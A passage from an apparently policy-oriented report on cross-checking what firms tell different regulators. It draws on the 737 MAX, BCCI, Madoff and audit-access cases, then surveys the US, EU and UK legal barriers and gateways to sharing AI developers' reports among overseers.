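After the Indonesian crash, the FAA reviewed its own certification of MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discovered that a draft of the unfinished review identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". The gaps were not breaches because the rules had not clearly required Boeing to supply the missing facts.

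Congress changed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A company seeking to certify an airliner must now give the FAA details of any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. It must also disclose failures it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and later changes that would materially alter what it has submitted. A knowing violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The 2016 redesign would clearly fall under these duties, and the 2012 simulator result probably would. The Act also requires manuals to describe such systems and limits what the FAA can delegate. Its closest measure to a cross-check inside the agency provides for teams from different specialisms to review novel designs together.

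In Europe, EASA stopped relying on the FAA for the 737 MAX. It insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and on doing its own review of the flight controls, well beyond MCAS, and its pilots flew their own test flights. The authorities still worked together where it helped. Good Morning America reported that in September 2020 officials and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London to review Boeing's proposed training, so that all four authorities saw the same proposal at once.

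The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and Canada and EASA followed in January 2021 on different terms. Both let pilots disable a distracting stall warning in some circumstances, unlike the FAA. EASA also temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings and got Boeing to commit to making the aircraft's angle readings more reliable. These differences are the best available evidence that independent review added something. EASA has said that it will examine more of the FAA's work on new American designs.

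The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the FAA for failing to adopt safety-assessment rules that an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The FAA did not issue them until August 2024, bringing its requirements closer to Europe's. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with employees doing certification work for the FAA, but still left room for retaliation against those employees, for example over pay.

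No published figures show whether manufacturers now disclose more, or whether FAA offices compare what they receive. Crash statistics are unlikely to show this soon. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average in 2019 at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, so a dangerous omission could take years to show up in the statistics.

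## Has sharing caught banks and securities firms?

A bank can put its holding company, subsidiaries, managers and auditors in different countries, so that no supervisor sees the whole bank. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did this from the 1970s until regulators closed it in July 1991. By then it had about a million depositors and losses in the billions of dollars.

### How BCCI divided its supervisors

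BCCI ran its group from London but had its holding company and one of its two main banks in Luxembourg. The other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, which did almost nothing to regulate the banks it licensed. Until 1987, BCCI also divided its accounts between two audit firms. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report on BCCI, quotes Luxembourg's authority as saying that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction.

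The Bank of England, then Britain's banking supervisor, regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and so as Luxembourg's responsibility. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested a restructuring that would have made the Bank the lead supervisor, but the Bank discouraged it. One of its directors, Brian Quinn, later explained, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." In December 1985, Bank of England examiners spent a week in BCCI's offices. One of them concluded that the real head office was in London and that the Bank was effectively the main supervisor. As a remedy, he proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its central staff elsewhere.

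BCCI also wanted to own American banks, and American regulators distrusted it. In 1981 CCAH, a company owned on paper by Middle Eastern investors, asked the Federal Reserve for permission to buy a banking group in the Washington area. The Fed suspected that BCCI was behind the bid, but approved the purchase after the investors and their lawyers said that BCCI was neither financing nor directing it. That was false, because BCCI had lent money against the shares and many of the investors were *nominees*, people who hold property for a hidden owner. The banking group later became First American.

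The Fed now had a specific statement on file, so any other body that knew of the loans or the nominees held evidence against it. Several did:

| When | Who had evidence | What reached the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| By 1981 | The Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, had reports of BCCI's possible use of nominees | Nothing, through an oversight |
| 1985–86 | The Treasury heard from the CIA that BCCI owned First American | Nothing |
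| Spring 1988 | European supervisors discussed the loans with BCCI's managers | Nothing until late 1989, when a Bank of England official mentioned the loans informally |
| September 1988 | US Customs taped a BCCI officer describing the secret ownership | The tape, in December 1990 |
| December 1988 to February 1989 | Tax investigators had evidence of the link | A briefing; a week later the Fed found no irregularity |
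| August 1989 | The New York District Attorney had an informant | A tip, on which the Fed took no immediate action |
| Spring 1990 | The Bank of England knew the scale of the loans | A reply that it was having difficulty getting the information |
| November 1990 | The District Attorney learned of an auditors' report on the loans | The tip that led to the Fed's investigation |

The Fed was partly to blame. It received at least three warnings in 1989 and did little with the first two. The tax investigators said they had offered it witnesses, though the Fed official who met them did not recall such an offer. Eight days after finding nothing irregular, the Fed approved First American's purchase of another bank. Other agencies also left the Fed out. In May 1989 the CIA's information went to six parts of the US government but not to the Fed.

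European supervisors formed a *supervisory college* for BCCI, a standing group of the authorities that oversee different parts of one bank, with members from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain. Hansard (1991) records a Treasury minister telling Parliament that it first met in May 1988, while the Senate chapter dates the meeting to April. BCCI's managers and auditors attended and discussed the large loans to CCAH's shareholders. Luxembourg's note of the meeting described CCAH as BCCI's stepping stone into the United States, the opposite of what the Fed had heard seven years earlier. The college considered inviting more members, perhaps including the Americans, but Swaleh Naqvi, a senior BCCI manager, objected that a larger group would be unmanageable. In the spring of 1989 the auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not paying interest,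 and neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any particular response.

### Why the Bank of England kept quiet

In December 1989, after the informal tip, the Fed asked CCAH's lawyer whether BCCI had lent money to the shareholders. He sent back a letter in which BCCI claimed that the information was confidential. The Fed then asked the Bank of England. On 18 April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". But the Bank was arranging for the government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family was among BCCI's largest depositors, to cover BCCI's losses, and it feared that a leak would start a run. It told the Fed that it had had trouble getting the information. According to the Senate investigators, the Bank was withholding the size of the loans, some $850 million, and so delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

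Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, argued that the evidence in 1990 pointed to individual frauds, which did not justify closing a bank, and that even a hint of official doubt would have been "the kiss of death". This is a reasonable argument for not warning depositors publicly, but a much weaker one for evading a question from another central bank, which could have kept the answer secret.

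The office of Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan District Attorney, broke the deadlock in November 1990 by telling the Fed that BCCI's auditors had described the loans in a report written the month before. A Fed examiner read the report in London on 10 December, and the Fed opened a formal investigation on 3 January 1991. On 22 June the Bank of England received a report it had commissioned, which described large-scale fraud. The Bank led the worldwide closure of BCCI on 5 July, when an indictment in New York was only weeks away. Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry criticised the Bank for not pursuing the truth about BCCI rigorously enough and for relying too heavily on the auditors, according to extracts published in The Independent.

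Comparing what the Fed had heard with what the auditors had found exposed BCCI's lie, but nearly ten years late. BCCI's supervisors had missed several earlier chances to make the same comparison, and secrecy law explains only some of those failures. The Bank of England withheld the figures because it had a stake in BCCI's survival. The Fed had its own stake in 1991, when it needed Abu Dhabi's money to keep First American open. According to the Senate investigators, it pressed Abu Dhabi less hard than it pressed the other shareholders.

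John Heimann, who ran the Comptroller's office in the late 1970s, described a smaller, more successful example to the Senate. Some owners held both state-chartered and nationally chartered banks, and moved assets between them to improve each bank's examination results. He testified that this stopped when the agencies began to coordinate their examinations, since the same asset could no longer appear at two banks. The account comes from the official responsible, but coordinating examinations is simple and requires no inside source.

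### The rules that followed

In July 1992 the committee of leading bank supervisors that meets in Basel issued four standards, published as the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992):

- a capable authority in the bank's home country should supervise the whole group, using consolidated accounts that it has verified;
- a bank should open in another country only with the consent of both the home and the host authority;
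- the home authority should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices;
- a host authority that finds any of these conditions unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

Two of BCCI's devices would have failed the first standard, because no authority supervised the whole group and for years no auditor covered all of it. The fourth standard helps enforce the others by making entry to a market depend on meeting them. The committee was much more cautious about sharing. It decided that how much supervisors told each other must remain largely "case-by-case", and asked them only to commit to cooperating on a best-efforts basis, particularly over documented allegations of fraud. The standards would therefore have barred a bank like BCCI, but they would not have required the Bank of England to answer the Fed.

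A law article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use to avoid it. The Basle Committee (1996) later published 29 recommendations for dealing with problems supervisors had met in applying the standards. From 1991, Congress required foreign banks in the United States to have consolidated supervision at home and to give American regulators access to information. The Senate investigators suggested a central database of every bank's applications, examination reports, audits and correspondence, open to all federal bank regulators. It would have let them see the Comptroller's reports on nominees alongside CCAH's application.

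Supervisory colleges became common after the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 governments called for one for every major cross-border financial firm. The EU wrote them into its banking law in 2009. The home supervisor normally chairs the college, and supervisors from the countries that host the bank's important branches and subsidiaries attend. Colleges work confidentially, so outsiders rarely learn whether one has caught a bank giving different accounts to different supervisors.

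### Two examinations of Madoff

Two SEC teams examined Bernard Madoff, and because they worked for the same agency, no border or secrecy law restricted what they could share. Madoff, a New York stockbroker, ran a *Ponzi scheme*, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. He claimed to earn steady profits from shares and options, but the trades were fictitious. He confessed in December 2008 and received a 150-year sentence.

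*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general at the time, lists six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. In 2003 a respected hedge fund manager sent the third to the SEC's examination office in Washington. The next year the New York office found a series of e-mails expressing worry about Madoff in another firm's files. Each office opened its own examination and looked mainly for *front-running*, trading for oneself ahead of customers' orders, although the complaints raised the possibility that Madoff was not trading at all.

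The Washington team had not entered its examination in the SEC's tracking system. The New York team learned of it in May 2005 from Madoff, who mentioned that the other examiners already had the information it was asking for. Washington had not known about New York's work until New York called. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that Washington then sent its working papers on 9 June, with no findings, status report or list of open questions.

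The two teams had material worth comparing. Both had lists of the clients for whom Madoff ran his strategy, and he kept changing his story, including about how many clients he had. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said that he had stopped using options after January 2004, which contradicted the complaint and press reports. But the examiners already knew of these contradictions and did not pursue them, so finding a few more in Washington's papers might have changed nothing. They tended to take each discrepancy back to Madoff and accept his answer.

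Outside data would have been harder to explain away. In December 2003 the Washington team drafted a letter asking the securities industry's own regulator for Madoff's trading records, but never sent it because reviewing the data would have taken too long. The New York office asked Barclays, through which Madoff claimed to clear trades. Barclays replied that his account showed no recent transactions and pointed to its British affiliate, which nobody contacted. The examiners later testified that their superior had not shown them the reply. Madoff also gave examiners the number of his account at the central clearing house. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC's left hand doesn't know what its right hand is doing*, he told Kotz that he expected them to call the clearing house on the Monday and thought the fraud was over. Consultants working for the inspector general later compared clients' statements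 with clearing records from early 2005 and concluded that the same check at the time would probably have revealed the fictitious trades.

The fruitless examinations also did some harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. When the SEC's enforcement staff opened a case after another complaint, they soon learned that both offices had already looked at the same allegations, according to testimony that the SEC later released. The enforcement staff also caught Madoff in falsehoods and let them pass. Telling examiners that a colleague has already examined a firm, without saying what was left unresolved, can make them less suspicious. The examination office accepted all 37 of the inspector general's recommendations. Examiners were to log every examination, write a closing report, check a sample of trades with an independent party and learn how to request records from foreign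 regulators.

### The IOSCO memorandum

Securities regulators already had a standard route for such requests. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created a multilateral *memorandum of understanding*, a written statement of how bodies intend to cooperate that does not normally bind them in law. It replaced separate two-party agreements that members had found cumbersome. A regulator investigating possible misconduct can ask any other signatory for records of securities and derivatives trades, bank and brokerage records, and the identity of an account's true owner. Signatories must be able to obtain and share this information, and their countries' bank secrecy rules may not prevent it.

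Before a regulator can sign, IOSCO has experts review its legal powers. Regulators that fall short go on a separate list, Appendix B, until their governments change the law, according to A-Team Insight. At one stage, 67 jurisdictions had qualified and another 43 had been reviewed but still had obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*. IOSCO also makes signing a condition of full membership, which gives governments a reason to pass the necessary laws.

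Requests under the memorandum rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, when it had well over a hundred signatories (IOSCO, 2022). IOSCO's 2026 work programme puts the number of signatories at 131. In 2017, IOSCO approved an enhanced version with stronger powers. Its signatories can obtain audit working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews and advise each other on freezing assets, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. The enhanced version has fewer members. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reported that three regulators joined the 27 existing signatories in 2025.

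The memorandum works on request, so it helps a regulator that already suspects something and knows whom to ask. The SEC could have used it to seek British records on Madoff, but would first have needed a reason to look. Regulators have also been slow to use such channels for new kinds of business. In a 2025 review of crypto firms, most of which operate worldwide, IOSCO found that cross-border sharing through existing mechanisms "remains relatively limited" because countries were still writing their rules. Regulators of frontier AI, which is newer still, have no common memorandum.

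### The dispute over Chinese auditors

The longest blocked exchange in securities regulation concerned audit papers. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign audit firms. China cited sovereignty and state secrets in refusing to let the board inspect auditors on the mainland, or auditors in Hong Kong whose clients had mainland operations. Hundreds of Chinese companies still sold shares to American investors. A 2013 memorandum let the board request documents for particular investigations, but not inspect auditors regularly.

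Congress eventually responded to the refusal with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years running. Congress later cut the period to two years. In August 2022 the board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete working papers and interview staff. Its inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had gained complete access for the first time.

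The board published its first results in May 2023. It had reviewed eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but it does not show that the client's accounts were false. American officials could not have found these deficiencies from the companies' filings, because the weaknesses were in the auditors' working papers.

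### Measuring the effect of sharing

Researchers have used the IOSCO memorandum as a natural experiment, because countries joined in different years. *Cross-Border Cooperation Between Securities Regulators* (Silvers, 2020) compared the SEC's enforcement against foreign companies before and after their home regulators signed, and found that signing strengthened enforcement. *Regulatory Cooperation and Foreign Portfolio Investment* (Lang, Maffett, Omartian et al., 2020) used the same signing dates and found that foreign funds invested more once the regulators concerned had joined. Investors apparently valued the added protection. The main difficulty is that many countries had to reform their laws to sign, so some of the effect may come from better regulation at home.

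Tax authorities provide a cleaner test. Since 2016, multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million have had to file a *country-by-country report* listing their revenue, profit, tax and employees in each country. The group normally files it with one tax authority, which sends it to the others. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, 2020) compared groups just above the threshold with similar groups just below it. The tax that affected groups paid or owed rose by one to two percentage points of their profits, but there was limited evidence that they had moved less profit to low-tax countries. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2022) found that affected groups put more staff and capital into European countries with favourable tax regimes. This makes the profits they declare there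 look better founded, but it doesn't necessarily mean they pay more tax.

These results show that firms change their behaviour when several authorities can see the same figures. They can't show how much of the change comes from exchanging the reports, because the rule also forced groups to compile information that many had never put in one document. They also don't measure how many inconsistencies authorities caught. Every tax authority receives the same report, so a group can't send each one a different version. A group can still file a local tax return that conflicts with the report, and an official who noticed could open an audit, although a use limit stops authorities from adjusting a tax bill based on the report alone.

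To count how often sharing has caught a firm, authorities would have to record each comparison they made, each discrepancy they found and how many discrepancies the firm could not explain. IOSCO publishes totals of requests, which don't distinguish requests that exposed a lie from those that confirmed an honest account.

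## What law stops overseers from telling each other?

The Bank of England chose not to tell the Federal Reserve about BCCI's loans, but officials in its position can often cite secrecy law as well. Some legal rules forbid officials to pass information on, while others only permit a body to refuse requests for it. Others allow sharing but attach a risk, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a document's legal protection, so cautious officials and companies keep quiet. For the overseers of AI developers, outright bans apply mainly to classified material and to sharing across national borders. US federal agencies may usually compare what a developer has told them, although the legal basis is less complete than one would expect.

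### Business secrets held by US agencies

The main criminal rule is the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. A federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or finances "to any extent not authorized by law" can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be removed from the job. Prosecutors must prove that the official knew a policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual. The act covers federal officers and employees, so it does not bind state officials in California or New York.

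The act's wording does not exempt disclosures to other federal agencies. In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), Justice Department lawyers considered whether the Commerce Department could routinely give exporters' confidential information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Commerce thought the act was an obstacle. The lawyers acknowledged that nobody had ever resolved whether it applies to transfers inside the government, though a literal reading seemed to forbid them. Like earlier opinions, theirs avoided the question by finding another law that authorised the transfer. The authorisation can be quite general. A subpoena is enough, as is a request from a congressional committee acting within its jurisdiction.

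The Paperwork Reduction Act authorises sharing for most routine reports. Under section 3510 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, an agency may give another agency information from a "collection of information" unless an applicable law prevents it, and the director of the White House budget office may order it to. The first agency's secrecy duties and penalties then apply to the second agency's staff too, which makes sharing easier because the sender doesn't have to negotiate protection for the information. The Justice Department concluded that a law prevents this sharing only if it bans sharing between agencies or all disclosure outside the agency, so a ban on release to the public is not normally enough.

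The act defines a collection of information as identical questions or reporting requirements for ten or more persons, which is a problem for AI because few companies train frontier models. The budget office's regulations reduce the problem by presuming that questions addressed to most of an industry reach ten. The act also excludes information gathered while investigating particular companies or conducting intelligence activities, so the subpoenas that the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 seem to fall outside section 3510. The FTC's own statute separately lets it give such material to federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. California's attorney general could probably qualify, but CAISI probably could not because it has no enforcement role.

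A federal agency's freedom to share information with other federal agencies does not extend to the states. Companies planning large mergers must file documents with the FTC and the Justice Department under a law that forbids the agencies to make those documents public. State attorneys general asked to see some of them, and in 1985 two federal appeals courts held, in *Mattox v. FTC* and *Lieberman v. FTC*, that showing them to state officials would violate the ban. If a similarly worded law covered an AI developer's report, a federal agency could not safely send the report to California officials.

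The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records. Its Exemption 4 allows, but does not require, agencies to refuse public requests for trade secrets and confidential business information. The Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) explains that the Trade Secrets Act turns this permission into a ban unless another law authorises the release. Companies can also sue to prevent a release. The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in 2019 in a case about food-stamp sales data. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that business information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, part of its guide to the Freedom of Information Act, notes that the exemption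 may now cover more than the Trade Secrets Act does, a question courts have not settled.

None of this prevents two agencies from comparing files, but it gives officials reason to worry about what a recipient might release. Between federal agencies, that worry is mostly unfounded. According to the Department of Justice's *Waiver & Discretionary Disclosure*, an exemption is lost only if the government has already made the same information public through an official, documented disclosure. A confidential handover to another agency would not ordinarily meet that test.

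### Research agreements

Federal laboratories can work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, in which each side contributes staff, equipment or expertise. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code provides that no trade secrets or confidential business information that a laboratory obtains from its partner "shall be disclosed". If the results of the joint work would have been confidential had they come from the partner, the laboratory's director may withhold them for up to five years, and the agency can allow up to 30 years in some cases, such as nuclear technology. If a developer tested its model with a federal laboratory under such an agreement, the law would prohibit disclosure of the company's confidential documents but would let the laboratory decide whether to withhold the test results.

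The ban has no exception and does not specify a recipient. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* treats it as a separate ground for refusing public requests. It is debatable whether the ban also stops the laboratory from telling another agency. Its absolute wording resembles that of the total bans that do block transfers under the Justice Department's 1981 reasoning. But it borrows its definition of a secret from FOIA, which concerns the public, and the same section preserves every agency's existing powers. A careful lawyer would probably ask the developer for consent before sharing anything, and a developer that had given another agency a different account would have reason to refuse.

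### Legal privilege

Privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice, and much of the work done to obtain it, from its opponents. Companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, so the fullest account of what went wrong may be privileged.

In most US federal courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one government agency loses the privilege against everyone. Qwest, a telephone company, gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under written confidentiality agreements, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that investors suing the company could have them too. Courts in the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, instead accept limited waivers, which leave the privilege intact against others. The Department of Justice guide describes a 1996 Missouri decision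 that treated a company's disclosure to a federal agency this way. English courts also generally accept limited waivers.

Legal privilege does not forbid overseers from talking to each other, but it makes a developer careful about what it hands over, especially when it faces a suit such as California's against OpenAI. One overseer may therefore receive a factual summary even though a fuller analysis exists, and another may receive a different summary.

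In banking, Congress has removed the risk that giving a regulator a privileged document waives the privilege. Since 2006, under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), anyone who submits a document to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority for supervisory purposes can still claim privilege against everyone else. A companion provision lets the agencies share privileged material with each other without waiving the privilege. The protection covers only the bodies that Congress listed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was not on the list when it opened in 2011, and banks hesitated to give it privileged documents until Congress added it in December 2012. No equivalent law covers CAISI, the Super Intelligence Force or the state offices that receive AI incident reports.

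### Classified assessments

Classification has mattered more to AI oversight since Executive Order 14409 set up the NSA's classified assessments of models' hacking abilities. The order's text in the Federal Register provides for sharing the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not mention state regulators or foreign overseers. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will count as covered frontier models, and that companies outside the United States may hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

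To see classified information, an official needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for the job. Under the order that has governed classification since 2009, an agency that receives a classified document may normally pass it to other eligible agencies without asking its author. But if the author has marked the document *originator controlled*, nobody may pass it on without the author's consent. If the NSA marked its assessments this way, CAISI could read one but could not show it to the Super Intelligence Force without the NSA's consent.

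The law does ban sharing classified information, with criminal penalties, but the agency that originated the information can lift the ban. State officials can obtain clearances, and the United States and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. In practice, though, the NSA has little reason to give the EU a detailed account of what American models can break into.

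The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer's own test results therefore do not become classified just because the NSA ran similar tests, and the AI Office can still demand them. But if the developer has also seen the NSA's assessment, it must leave that out of its answer. The AI Office would then receive a lawful but partial account, and could not easily tell whether the developer had withheld anything else. The result of a cross-check can also become classified, because the 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something that the separate facts do not.

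### The European Union

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU officials to keep professional secrets, in particular information about companies, even after they leave office. In the *Bank Austria* case of 2006, an EU court held that this duty protects information only if a limited number of people know it, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. The duty therefore does not cover everything a company marks as confidential.

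Article 78 of the AI Act applies a similar duty of confidentiality to everyone involved in enforcing the Act, including the AI Office and national authorities. They must protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the integrity of inspections. But paragraph 4 preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the article does not prevent the AI Office from telling a national authority what a developer said. Under Article 75, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

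Article 78(2) could hinder a cross-check. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. An overseer that fully complied might have nothing left to compare if a conflicting account surfaced two years later.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of countries outside the EU where necessary. They must follow the relevant international and trade agreements, and must first have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The term "regulatory authorities" may not cover CAISI or the UK's AISI, which have no power to regulate, and it is unclear whether an emergency office in a single American state counts as an authority of a third country. The AI Office could argue for a broad reading,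 but an official deciding whether to send a developer's trade secrets abroad would want a firmer legal basis.

EU law also restricts what a recipient does with shared information. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national competition authorities could not use documents the Commission had gathered as evidence in their own proceedings. The Court added that the authorities did not have to suffer from "acute amnesia" and could treat what they had read as grounds for opening an investigation, then gather the evidence themselves. Cross-checking what an AI developer tells different regulators requires little more than this.

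EU authorities must sometimes consult each other. Germany's competition authority ruled in 2019 that Meta had abused its market power, partly because of how it combined users' personal data, which is normally a matter for data protection authorities. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider whether a company has broken data protection law when an abuse case requires it. It must first check whether the competent data protection authority or the Court has already decided on the same conduct, and may not depart from any such decision. If it has doubts, or the data protection authority is still investigating, it must consult that authority, which must reply within a reasonable time. If no reply comes, the competition authority may continue its own investigation.

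The ruling rests on the general duty of EU authorities to cooperate sincerely, so it should also apply to AI. An authority examining a developer's privacy practices could not ignore what the AI Office had already decided about the same conduct. The duty arises when one authority must interpret rules that another enforces. It does not require authorities to exchange files on a developer to check whether it has told them the same thing.

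### The United Kingdom

The UK's AISI is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and was not created by statute. Ministers may generally do whatever an ordinary person may do unless a law prevents them, so AISI needs no gateway (a law permitting disclosure) to share information with another body. It must still respect its contracts, data protection law, official secrets law and the *duty of confidence*, a rule that judges developed. Under the test from *Coco v. Clark* (1969), a company can sue if the recipient received confidential information in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, then used it without permission.

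A strong public interest can override that duty. In *Woolgar v. Chief Constable of Sussex* (1999), the police had interviewed a nurse after a patient's death and brought no charges. Her professional regulator asked for the interview. The Court of Appeal allowed the police to hand it over because the regulator was investigating a matter of public health and safety, but held that they should normally warn the person concerned first, so that he or she could ask a court to intervene. AISI could make the same argument for telling a regulator about a dangerous model, but a judge might later disagree, and AISI would risk losing the developer's cooperation.

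Regulators established by statute are more restricted. They have only the powers that Parliament gave them, and many commit a crime if they share information without a gateway. Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority may not disclose confidential information unless both whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns consent. The same restriction binds anyone who obtains the information from the authority, and a breach can carry up to two years in prison. Regulations made under section 349 create gateways for listed bodies and purposes. Suppose a bank told the authority that a developer's model had behaved dangerously. Without a suitable gateway, the authority could not tell AISI unless both the bank and the developer agreed. AISI could tell the authority about a similar fault much more easily.

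### Laws against giving data to foreign authorities

Some countries also have *blocking statutes*, which forbid companies to give certain information to foreign governments. A French law of 1968, which Parliament strengthened in 1980, bars French companies from giving foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information if this would harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also bars them from supplying evidence for foreign proceedings except through channels agreed by treaty. A company that receives a request for such information or evidence must report it to a French government office, which advises it on whether the law applies. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities.

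These laws mainly bind the company, and an overseer that already has the information can often share it under its own rules. But the laws reduce what each overseer receives and give a developer a lawful explanation for the gap, though that explanation does not always succeed. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could still order a French company to produce evidence despite the French law, so the company could face penalties in one country for obeying the other.

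| Rule | Who must follow it | Effect on telling another overseer | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | US federal officials | Forbids it unless another law authorises it; unsettled between federal agencies | A statute, a regulation or, in practice, the owner's consent |
| FOIA Exemption 4 | US agencies answering the public | None; permits refusal to the public | Not needed |
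| Research-agreement statute | US federal laboratories | Forbids disclosing the partner's secrets; unsettled between agencies | The partner's consent |
| Loss of privilege | Nobody; a risk for the developer | Makes the developer hold documents back | A law like the one for banks |
| Classification | Anyone with access | Forbids it to people without clearance, and to anyone if originator controlled | The originating agency |
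| Articles 339 and 78 | EU and national officials | Permits exchange within the EU; limits it outside | A confidentiality arrangement |
| Duty of confidence | UK AISI | Forbids it unless the public interest is strong enough | The developer's consent |
| Section 348 | UK financial regulators | Forbids it, with criminal penalties | A gateway, or consent |
| Blocking statutes | Companies | Cut what a foreign overseer receives | Government approval or a treaty |

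Lawyers have three main ways around these barriers: a gateway in statute, an agreement that guarantees equivalent protection, and the company's own consent.

### A gateway in statute: California and New York

California's SB 53 lets overseers pass on some reports, but its wording limits this sharing. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the attorney general or Cal OES may send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

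Cal OES could therefore send an incident report to CAISI. It is less clear that it could send one to New York, because "state agencies" in a California statute would normally mean California's own. British and EU agencies are not on the list. The statute does not expressly forbid other transfers, and California's public-records law preserves a document's secrecy when an office gives it to another governmental agency that agrees to keep it confidential. But when a legislature lists some recipients, courts often assume it meant to exclude others.

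The clause also omits the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may be the most valuable documents the state receives. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. The committee analysis of *SB 53* lists this confidentiality among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The clause does not require Cal OES to send anything, and it does not limit what recipients may do with a report or require them to keep it secret.

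New York's law permits wider sharing. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) lets the new state office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) places that office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general. It may consider the risks to trade secrets and security, which California's officials must consider. The section does not limit recipients to the United States, so the office could at least argue that the EU's AI Office qualifies. Like California, New York lets developers follow a suitable federal reporting standard instead of its own, but they must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government.

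From January 2027, New York can send its internal-use summaries to California, although California may not be able to send its own to New York. Cal OES could then compare the two without disclosing anything. A cross-check needs only one of the two bodies to have the legal power to share, as long as the body that receives the document can act on what it finds.

### Agreements with equivalent protection

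An agreement works where a statute already permits sharing on condition that the recipient protects the information. Examples are Article 78(5) of the AI Act and the FDA's power to give inspection findings to foreign regulators. The sending body checks whether the recipient's law lets it keep the material secret, including from freedom-of-information requests and court orders. The recipient then promises in writing to keep the information confidential, and normally accepts limits on using it and passing it on. Finally, an official decides whether to send a particular document.

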